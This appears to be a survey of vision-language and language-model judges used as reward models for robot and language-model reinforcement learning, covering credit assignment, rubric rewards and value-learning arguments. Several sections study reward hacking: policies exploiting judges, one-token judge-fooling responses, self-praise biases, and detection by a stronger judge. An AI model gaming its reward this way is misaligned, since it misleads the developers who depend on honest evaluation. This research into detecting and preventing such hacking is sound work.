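A physical robot has only its cameras and sensors, with no simulator record to check a reward against. Someone usually has to watch and label each attempt, or write a reward by hand for each task. Since late 2025, several groups have replaced that person with a vision-language model that uses camera images to score the robot's attempt against the instruction.

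### Making failures out of successful videos

Large collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, because people recorded them to show robots what to do. Open X-Embodiment, for example, has about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. A reward model trained only on these would have few examples from which to learn when to give a low score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure by pairing the same videos with different instructions.

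GPT-5 mini describes each robot video and plans instructions that the same video would satisfy to different degrees. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove deserves the highest score for its original instruction. The video shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and no progress on "clean the pot on the stove". Qwen3, a small language model, writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini then rejects any set whose scores don't fit. The researchers also cut successful videos short to pair the original instruction with an unfinished attempt.

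The score runs from 1 to 5 and describes how things stand at the end of the episode:

- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
- 2: there is a small change in the right direction.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
- 4: only one minor requirement is unmet.
- 5: every requirement is met.

Lee and colleagues added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored real successes and failures. They used 45,072 examples in all to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

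### How accurate the scores are

The accompanying benchmark has 2,831 episodes, each with a human-verified score. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the verified ones. Of the 22 models tested, RoboReward 8B had the lowest error at 0.665, about two thirds of a level, down from 0.892 before fine-tuning. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.691 and GPT-5 had 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind designed for robotics, came eleventh with 0.906. All the general-purpose models date from 2025, so the ranking doesn't cover newer ones available in late 2026.

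The artificial failures account for much of RoboReward's accuracy. Without them, the error of the 4B version rose from 0.845 to 1.450, and leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. These figures are averages, and error varied widely between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

The benchmark may also favour GPT-5 mini and models trained on its labels. GPT-5 mini helped create and check the artificial failures, and the people verifying the scores could read its explanations. On the RoboArena episodes, where people gave the original scores, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.862, slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B without fine-tuning (0.847). RoboReward 8B still did better than both, with an error of 0.768.

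Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on recordings matters for learning. They saved the model at several stages of its training and used each version to improve policies on three simulated tasks. The correlation between a version's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.83.

This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' results in games, where judges that were accurate on recordings still rewarded agents for the wrong behaviour. One likely reason is that the simulated robots started from policies trained on demonstrations, so they probably stayed closer to situations the reward model had seen. The versions also came from a single model trained on the same tasks. The correlation is therefore a good reason to choose the more accurate model in a familiar setting, but it is weaker evidence about new tasks or agents that explore widely.

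### RoboReward on a robot arm

Lee and colleagues then trained a WidowX arm to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and to pull out a drawer. The robot started with a *diffusion policy*, which turns random noise into a movement by refining it in several steps. An algorithm called DSRL learns which starting noise leads to good movements. The policy received the goal as a picture, so the sentence affected the robot only through the reward.

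Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode and one reward at the end of each episode. In one condition a person watched and gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the other two, a model gave its 1-to-5 score. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
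| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward's advantage over Gemini on the monkey task, 10 successes to 2, is unlikely to be due to chance. Its gap with the person, 10 successes to 15, could easily be due to chance in so few trials. The person's reward was also binary while the models' rewards had five levels, so any difference in results may not be due to accuracy alone.

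A person could easily spot Gemini's errors on these tasks. It gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper had slumped beside the handle and the drawer was still closed, but only 2 when the robot had opened the drawer. It also gave 5 for a monkey hanging in the air above the towel.

When the researchers asked Gemini for a detailed description of the first video, it described the objects correctly but added a grasp and a pull that hadn't happened. An entailment check on that description would also have rewarded the robot.

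### Scoring the progress between two moments

RoboReward's single score doesn't indicate which part of an episode went well. Tan and colleagues built Robo-Dopamine around a model that estimates how much progress the robot made between two moments. The model receives the instruction, pictures of the start and of the finished task, and images from several cameras at both moments, so the goal is described in pictures as well as words.

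The training labels come from demonstrations that people have divided into subtasks. Each subtask gets an equal share of the total progress $\Phi$, however long it takes. In a task with four subtasks, completing the first brings the progress to 0.25 even if it took half of the time. The model then learns to predict a *hop* between moments $p$ and $q$:

$$H(p,q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q \text{ comes later in the demonstration} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q \text{ comes earlier} \end{cases}$$

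A move from 0.8 to 0.9 is a hop of 0.5 because it covers half the remaining distance. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a hop of −0.5 because it loses half what the robot had achieved. Each hop is a fraction of the distance left to gain or lose, so errors can't push the total above 1 or below 0, as they could in a sum of plain differences.

Errors can still accumulate within those limits, so the system averages three estimates of progress: one built up hop by hop, one measured from the start, and one measured back from the picture of the finished task. On three real tasks, robots succeeded 85.0% of the time with all three estimates and between 62.5% and 70.0% with only one.

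The reward at each step combines completion with potential-based shaping:

$$r = r_{\text{done}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The completion reward $r_{\text{done}}$ is 1 when the estimated progress reaches 0.95 and 0 otherwise.

On the same three tasks, removing the potential-based shaping lowered success from 85.0% to 41.3%. The robots learned to reach nearly finished states and stay there, as the earlier analysis of raw progress rewards predicts. The account of this test doesn't specify whether the version without shaping kept the completion reward, so removing both parts of the formula may have caused the drop.

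### When the same model decides that the task is done

Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the best policy under the completion reward stays the best. In Robo-Dopamine, the completion reward and the shaping both use the same model's progress estimate, so the guarantee doesn't protect against errors in that estimate. For example, one task is to fit a block with four holes onto four pegs. If the model estimates progress at 0.95 when the block is resting crookedly on top of the pegs, the robot receives the completion reward, and the best policy may be to leave the block there.

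There are two smaller gaps. First, each hop-by-hop estimate depends on earlier ones, so identical scenes can have different potentials unless the state includes that history. Second, the proof by Tan and colleagues covers tasks that continue indefinitely, while real episodes end.

They did test how well the model recognises completion. It sorted 180 recorded attempts into successes, partial successes and failures with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for GPT-5. The general-purpose models often mistook near misses for successes. But the test used recordings and a different rule from the 0.95 threshold, so it doesn't show how often a robot in training received a completion reward without completing the task.

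An optional safeguard compares the estimate measured from the start with the one measured back from the goal. The two tend to disagree in unfamiliar scenes, so the system gives less weight to an update when they do:

$$w = \exp\left(-\alpha\left(\frac{\Phi_B - \Phi_F}{\bar\Phi}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\Phi_F$ and $\Phi_B$ are the two estimates and $\bar\Phi$ is their average. With $\alpha = 20$, used in one simulator setup, estimates of 0.52 and 0.48 give a weight of 0.88. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 give a weight of only 0.04, so the system keeps its old estimate almost unchanged. This weighting can't catch an error that both estimates share, such as a crooked block that looks finished from either direction.

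Tan and colleagues also compared the full reward with a reward given only for success. Over eight real tasks, the full reward led to 95.2% success and the success-only reward to 68.0%. Over ten simulated tasks, the two were almost equal, at 81.0% and 79.9%, but the full reward reached 80% of its final success rate in 395 episodes, compared with 560 for the success-only reward. The simulator result is what we would expect from shaping. The larger difference on real robots may mean that the training was too short for the success-only reward to catch up.

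Training began with 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task, and a person corrected unsafe movements. Imitating 50 demonstrations without reinforcement learning led to only 9.8% success, so most of the improvement came from the reinforcement learning that followed. Tan and colleagues say the robots reached 95% success in about 150 attempts, or one hour of robot time. But their results define that number as the attempts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate, which is about 76% success.

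### Learning from comparisons with failed attempts

Failed attempts are hard to score for progress. If a robot carries a marker nearly all the way to a pen holder and then drops it, people could reasonably disagree about how much progress remains, but they would agree much more easily that a successful attempt is better. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to train a reward model on more than a million recordings, including many failures without progress labels.

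Robometer learns to predict which of two videos better fits an instruction. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. In others, one video shows a different task. The rest pair a successful video with a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. On successful demonstrations, the model also learns to predict progress at every frame and whether the task is complete. When a robot is learning, the model takes a single video as input and predicts only progress and completion.

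Liang and colleagues evaluated these choices on recordings from six unfamiliar scenes. One measure was the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful videos. The other was Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

| Training | Progress against time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
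| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure hardly changed while the second doubled. A model that raised its score steadily in every video would do perfectly on the first measure, even if it gave failures and successes the same final score. Researchers, including Tan and colleagues, often report the first measure for robot reward models, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will reject a failure.

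For the robot test, Liang and colleagues started from π0, a large pretrained policy, and again used DSRL. The policy's success rate at putting a bowl on the table rose from 20% before training to 85% after about 45 minutes with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward 4B. The reward model also determined when each episode had succeeded and should end, so people only had to reset the objects.

This made false positives more harmful. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The robot was rewarded for the mistake, and the episode ended before it could correct it. A mistaken match in Somniloquy would have the same two effects, since a first-arrival reward also ends the rollout.

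In one task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. A vision-language model divided the instruction into stages, and the robot moved to the next stage when the reward model predicted success, much as in a reward machine. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, partly because RoboReward changed stages at the wrong times.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward. Liang and colleagues used the 4B version, which ranked attempts slightly better than the 8B version in their own evaluation but had a larger error on RoboReward's benchmark. They also used its scores to guide the robot during the episode, although Lee and colleagues designed the model to score complete episodes. A model trained with Robometer's method on only RoboReward's data had a ranking score of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B. So the method helped on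 its own, but the larger dataset helped more.

### Starting from random movements

A pretrained policy already behaves roughly sensibly, which limits how many strange situations the reward model has to judge. The robots in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) lacked this protection because they began with random movements, and they had no demonstrations, success labels or other rewards.

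SOLE-R1 is a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that writes brief reasoning before each score. It receives the instruction, the first frame, several recent frames and its own previous score. It states what has changed, whether the change helps and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100. As with Robometer, the training data includes artificial failures, which the researchers made by adding random movements to simulated demonstrations and reversing parts of real videos.

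SOLE-R1 was tested on 40 tasks, most of them in four simulators and the rest on a real robot arm. Robots trained with its rewards reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robots trained with RoboReward or Robometer almost never succeeded outside one simulator, MetaWorld. Both reward models had worked much better on pretrained robots, which suggests that a reward model can be good enough to improve a competent policy but not to train one from scratch.

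To identify exploitation, Schroeder and colleagues compared *perceived success*, the highest progress the reward model predicted, with true success. When perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has found behaviour that the model wrongly rewards. This was the main type of failure when GPT-5 and Gemini were the reward models. In SOLE-R1's failures, both values were more often low. The model correctly predicted little progress, but its scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

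How SOLE-R1 failed depended on its training data. When the researchers removed all the artificial failures except simple reversals, robots exploited the model much more, because it gave high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal. When they removed the written reasoning, the scores became flatter and missed small but important changes, so robots learned less but didn't exploit the model as much.

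SOLE-R1 rewards the robot at every step in proportion to its current progress, rather than for changes in progress. Over a long episode, this ranks policies the same way as the raw progress increments that Tan and colleagues warn against, so the robot with the plug would again do best to hold still. Yet Schroeder and colleagues tried potential-based shaping and found SOLE-R1's simpler reward sufficient.

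The tasks may explain the difference. Tan and colleagues chose several that need great precision, such as fitting the block onto its pegs, where a failed last step can undo earlier work. If pushing a window a little further can't make things worse, a robot gains nothing by stopping just before the end. SOLE-R1's robots also got no success signal, so finishing a task presumably didn't end the episode and kept earning the highest reward. To settle the question, someone would have to test both rewards on the same risky task.

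### One score per episode or one per step

The four systems solve the timing problem in different ways.

| System | When the robot gets its reward | Starting point in the robot tests |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | Once, at the end of the episode | Pretrained policy, 5% to 10% success |
| Robo-Dopamine | At every step for the discounted change in progress, plus 1 on completion | Policy trained on 20 to 30 demonstrations |
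| Robometer | At every step for progress, with a separate success prediction | Pretrained policy, 20% success |
| SOLE-R1 | At every step, in proportion to progress | Random movements |

A model that gives one score at the end can use the whole video to judge the attempt, but the robot still has to work out which movements led to the score. RoboReward's robot experiments used a discount factor of 0.97, so at the first step of a full 70-step episode, the final score is discounted to about 12% of its value. Movements made after the drawer has opened also receive credit. The delay evidently didn't prevent learning on these short tasks, because the robot trained with a person's end-of-episode rewards reached success rates of 75% and 90%.

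When a robot receives a score at every step, a good grasp earns a reward almost immediately. Liang and colleagues found a related benefit when robots learned from a fixed mixture of good and poor recordings. Robometer's rewards worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces a reward 30 steps away to about 4% of its value, compared with 74% at 0.99. The robot could rely on nearby rewards and ignore distant ones, which makes value estimates less noisy. On two tasks, the robot succeeded on average 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with the best alternative.

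However, scoring every step takes more computation and gives the robot many more chances to find a mistake in the scoring. Tan and colleagues list their reward model's slowness as a problem for future work. SOLE-R1 can reduce the computation by scoring only some steps and interpolating linearly between them. If the robot grasps an object between two scored steps, interpolation spreads the credit for the grasp over all the steps in between.

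Progress scores can help even when they don't make rewards arrive earlier. In Lee and colleagues' simulated tasks, every reward came at the end, but a learned 1-to-5 score still trained the robot much faster than a learned yes-or-no judgement. It did almost as well as the simulator's true yes-or-no reward. A yes-or-no reward is therefore adequate when the judgement is correct. When the judgement is wrong, a graded score may do less harm, because an error of one level changes the reward less than turning a 0 into a 1.

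None of the robot experiments compares giving a judge's score once with giving the same judge's score at every step. The closest comparison is between Robo-Dopamine's full reward and the success-only reward, and it favours giving information at every step. The difference between RoboReward and Robometer is harder to interpret because their training data and objectives also differ.

The tasks are also short and few. RoboReward's robot test had two tasks, and Robometer's main online test had one single-stage task and one two-stage task. SOLE-R1 covered many more, but mostly in simulation, and each real-robot result came from one training run. In a long, cluttered simulated task, Schroeder and colleagues used SOLE-R1 to steer a pretrained policy towards one of several possible goals. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, while a reward given only for success failed completely. Liang and colleagues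 point out that Robometer receives only a sample of the frames and may miss important earlier events in long tasks. It also has no tactile information about whether a grasp is secure, so it may keep rewarding a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

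## Training language models against written criteria

A language model's output is already text, so another model can compare it with a written goal without a narrator or a camera. The language model is the policy, and each *token* (a word or part of a word) is an action. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far. A judge, usually a second language model, scores the finished answer against the criteria, and that score is the reward. By then the policy has taken hundreds or thousands of actions, and the score doesn't show which ones mattered.

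### From entailment to rubrics

An early version of this approach used entailment, as Barker and Leonetti's check does. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded a summary when an entailment model found that the source article implied it. But a model can earn this reward by copying a dull sentence from the article, and Roit and colleagues warn that more consistent summaries may be less informative.

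Constitutional AI (2022) applied written goals to a model's general conduct. A model criticises or compares answers against a list of principles that is the same for every prompt, and training uses those judgements as feedback for the policy. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, contrast these fixed principles with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that can be specific to one prompt.

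Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion $j$ is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with a weight $w_j$ of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.9. The judge decides whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

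One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with severe acidosis. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidosis all at once is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the dose of 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, even though the question asked for the dose.

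In another version, which worked best overall, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to train Qwen2.5-7B and tested the resulting model on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge had to go on during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No criteria or reference answer | 23.9% |
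| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favours models trained with rubrics. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't give them this advantage, the best rubric method improved on direct scoring by about 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. A single generic rubric did worse than rubrics specific to each question.

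### Comparison with checkable rewards

In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result against a known answer or a set of tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check is a rubric with a single criterion, but they didn't compare rewards from these checks with rewards from multi-criterion rubrics on the same problems.

In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), a judge with a list of typical reasoning errors trained better models than a judge without one, in both mathematics and coding. In mathematics, it also beat the standard checkable reward, in which a program checks only the final answer. This is plausible because such a program also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning.

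The same survey also reports that combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, using rubric and rule-based rewards in a ratio of 9 to 1. The rule-based part limits *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

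### One advantage for every token

Many of these systems use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores, so it doesn't need a critic. As *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) sets it out, answer $i$ with score $R_i$ gets the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the answer gets this same number, which raises the token's probability if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative.

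Suppose the policy writes four answers to the bicarbonate question. Their rubric scores, rounded to one decimal place, appear below. The scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.316.

| Answer | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| A: the formula, a digression about the kidneys, then the partial dose with full reasons | 1.0 | +1.26 |
| B: the formula and the partial dose, but no use of the patient's blood values | 0.8 | +0.63 |
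| C: the formula and the blood values, but the full dose | 0.4 | −0.63 |
| D: the formula and the full dose, with nothing else | 0.2 | −1.26 |

In answer A, the digression gets as much credit as the decision to give only part of the dose. In answer D, the correct formula gets −1.26, although it earned the only points that D received. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that credit is always uniform in this way when the only reward is a final score. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) adds that GRPO reinforces repeated checks and abandoned lines of thought along with the useful steps, so models learn to write more than they need to.

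The errors partly cancel. If all four answers are equally long and begin with the formula in the same words, the formula's four advantages add up to zero and its probability doesn't change. The digression appears only in A, so this update makes it more likely, but in another group it may appear in a poor answer and become less likely. Over many groups, credit for an irrelevant passage should cancel out, like credit for wandering after a visit to the red key.

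Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, make this argument for GRPO. They show that with large groups, the average update approximately credits each token with its effect on the chance of success, apart from a scaling factor. They also trained a model to find inputs that make a short program produce a required output, rewarding only the final answers. On familiar kinds of problem, the model worked backwards through the program in 85% of its responses instead of guessing by brute force. Rewarding the outcome can therefore teach a good method, but on three of four harder problem sets the model used this method in fewer than 50% of its responses.

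The main problem with giving every token the same credit is noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's update into the token's own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens. In a long answer, the other tokens' contributions can be far larger, so the update for a minor token depends mostly on them.

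Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a judge's random error into a full-sized update. If three answers score 0.80 and the fourth scores 0.81, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, more than answer A got for being clearly the best. If all the scores are equal, there is no update. With a yes-or-no reward, eight answers per prompt and a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups contain no success and therefore produce no update.

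### Measuring a step by resampling from it

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each step of an answer contributes. It has the model finish the answer nine times from a given point and uses the share of correct results as the value of that point. A step's credit is the change in value from just before it to just after it. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it, the step gets 0.56. A repeated check that leaves the count at eight gets 0. With nine samples, each value has a standard error of up to 0.17, so small contributions are hard to detect in a single answer.

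Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that, for most of training, the critic in PPO, the usual alternative, identified the best of five possible next steps little more often than chance. On mathematics problems, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one.

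A much larger comparison with GRPO gave the opposite result. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models in a total of 1,668 runs. Their resampling method cut each answer at five fixed positions and sampled four continuations from each cut. The continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated, so plain GRPO could make 584 updates with the tokens that resampling used for 50. The table shows the resampling results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems.

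| What the two methods had in common | Accuracy compared with plain GRPO |
|---|---|
| The same number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| The same training time | 7.8 points lower |
| The same number of generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

The first row is consistent with VinePPO's finding that better credit assignment makes each update more useful. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit at equal token counts to 6.8 points.

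The results don't contradict each other outright. VinePPO's time savings were over PPO, which also has to train a critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues cut answers at the ends of reasoning steps, while Singh and colleagues' fixed positions can fall in the middle of one. But anyone choosing between GRPO and resampling for a small model should give more weight to the newer study, which measured all the computation both methods used. Both studies used checkable rewards. With a rubric, resampling would take even more computation, because the judge would have to score 20 continuations in addition to each answer.

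Singh and colleagues gained more by training on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time. This raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 points with the same number of tokens, because fewer groups had identical scores. Even this gain was modest, since doubling the initial learning rate of plain GRPO came within half a point of it.

### Judging the steps directly

Scoring each step without resampling takes less compute. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* gives a step more credit when later steps use its information and it contributes to the answer. In the bicarbonate example, the formula would get credit because the dose depends on it, while the digression about the kidneys would not.

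However, a step can look useful without changing the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* treats the scores of judges and learned step-reward models as proxies for causal credit until someone has compared them with real interventions or continuations. Singh and colleagues made such a comparison by measuring the cosine similarity between the update each kind of step reward produced and an independent estimate of the best direction, looking only at the part of the update that whole-answer credit can't supply. The similarity was 0.84 for the resampling reward. It was −0.01 for a reward computed from how far the model's token probabilities had moved since the start of training, which was no better than randomly shuffling the resampling reward.

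Good direction did not guarantee better accuracy either. When Singh and colleagues gave the resampling reward a high weight, its similarity stayed above 0.96 throughout training, but the model's accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. They suspect that the model over-optimised the reward.

### Credit for turns in long tasks

An agent that browses the web or repairs software takes many turns, each consisting of a model response and the environment's reaction. *From Reasoning to Agentic* mentions a software benchmark where attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an attempt fails because of one bad command at turn 3, GRPO also penalises everything else the agent did.

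Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO is also biased when rewards arrive during the task, because the total reward at turn 10 includes rewards from turns 1 to 9. But their formula for the bias contains only quantities fixed before the agent acted at turn 10. These quantities add noise to the update but, like a baseline, don't change its average direction.

One remedy, GiGPO, looks for states that recur across attempts and compares the actions taken from them (*Resolving Action Bottleneck*, 2026). Suppose four attempts at a household task all reach a desk with a book on it. In two of them the agent takes the book and later succeeds, and in the other two it walks away and fails. Taking the book then gets positive credit, whatever the agent did earlier. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) notes that GiGPO requires the states to match exactly. Such matches should be common in a small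 simulated house but rarer in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.1 million products.

Once a training method has assigned credit to a turn, it must still distribute that credit among the turn's tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) points out that these are separate problems and that solving one can interfere with solving the other. For example, if training averages over all tokens, a 200-token action has ten times the influence of a 20-token action with the same credit.

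*VETTA* (2026) assigns credit to both turns and tokens. In one successful attempt at examining a book under a lamp, the agent went to a desk, picked up the book and switched on the lamp. The three turns got credits of 1.494, 2.348 and 1.875. VETTA then adjusts the credit of each token within a turn, with adjustments that average zero. In the last turn, this raised the credit for the word "desklamp" to 2.296. All three turns were necessary, so the example doesn't test whether the method can identify a useless turn.

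Records of past attempts may not contain enough information to show which action was better. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives a proof, which we can illustrate with an agent that chooses between two buttons. The agent sees a setting that the record omits, always presses the matching button, and always succeeds. If one button works under both settings and the other works only under its own, the record is the same whichever button is the better one, so no method can identify it from the record. Finding out would require restoring the earlier situation and pressing the other button. This is easy with a partly written answer, which is why VinePPO works on mathematics problems, but a live website usually can't return to an earlier state.

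### Text that only sounds compliant

All these methods distribute whatever reward the judge gives, even when the answer doesn't deserve it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges sometimes accept a response containing only "Thought process:" or "Solution", even when they have the correct answer for comparison. This particular fault is fairly simple to fix, since a judge trained with truncated answers as examples of failure had a false positive rate near zero on these tricks.

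Errors on ordinary prose are harder to remove. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects.

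Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they had to assume something it hadn't stated, or when it mentioned only a related topic. On the bicarbonate question, a judge might count "correct the acidosis cautiously" as a recommendation of 150 milliequivalents.

Uniform credit may help such habits spread. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. A model trained with that bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. Models began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, though this pattern rests on six runs. On an instruction-following dataset, models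 began exploiting favoured words around step 116 and self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, at about step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good work it accompanies, as we'd expect when every token gets the same advantage.

A judge's size and price are poor guides to how well it will work as a reward. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models with a range of judges on medical, legal and financial questions. Training with one inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge tested, and its grading cost 98.8% less than that of the frontier models used for evaluation. However, they chose this judge after seeing the results, and very weak judges could leave a model worse than before training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based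 Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a specialised 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained a better policy than a general 8-billion-parameter one, which needed 10.7 times as much judging time.

Developers can also watch for hacking during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge grade the policy every 20 steps and treats it as the warning sign when that judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't produce this pattern. But if the stronger judge marks down long answers, its scores could fall simply because the answers are getting longer.

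Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Plesner and colleagues' evaluation would probably not detect this problem, because their frontier judges also graded by rubric.

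Rubrics can include pitfall criteria, which describe what an answer should avoid, but these are difficult to write in advance. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the model writing the rubrics couldn't anticipate the mistakes the policy would make.

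## Arguments about which concept a capable agent learns to value

Nobody can write down every mistake a model might make, so a goal stated in words always leaves something out. People who follow instructions can usually fill the gaps because they understand what the speaker wants. Some AI safety researchers hope that a capable agent could fill them too, if its developers could direct it at a concept it already has. Others argue that even a correct reward, given at the right moment, may teach the agent to value something else. The debate is mostly conceptual and concerns agents far more capable than those that learned to find a key or open a drawer.

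### Using words to find a concept in the world model

A reward for "go to the red key" could count the red pixels in the agent's camera view, but the agent could then earn it by standing close to a red ball. A good world model has to track the key even when it is out of view, so it needs some internal representation of the key itself. If developers trained one model on both text and sensor data, the words "red key" might activate the same representation. The agent could then earn reward for plans that the model expects to end at the key, whatever the camera shows.

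*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes an ambitious version of this. People care about abstract things, which are hard to connect to anything a sensor can measure. The essay argues that researchers could solve this problem without understanding an AI's plans or motives if they could read its world model well enough to find the right concept. They could then retrain the AI on that concept, or discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it. Barker and Leonetti also trained new policies inside a frozen world model, but they had a translator, so they didn't need to find out how the model stores a key.

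The essay relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different minds studying the same world end up with roughly the same concepts. It also predicts that a capable AI will keep its knowledge in one consistent format, but acknowledges that the evidence for this is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention it when writing about Rome. If a model's knowledge is scattered like this, it may have no single concept of human welfare for developers to find.

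*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) doesn't require anyone to put the goal into words. Instead, a program would locate a particular person, the operator, in the world model and infer what they want from what the model predicts they would do. If the operator's policy is $\pi$, each possible utility function $U$, which scores the ways events could unfold, gets a probability of

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\big[V_U(\pi') \ge V_U(\pi)\big]}$$

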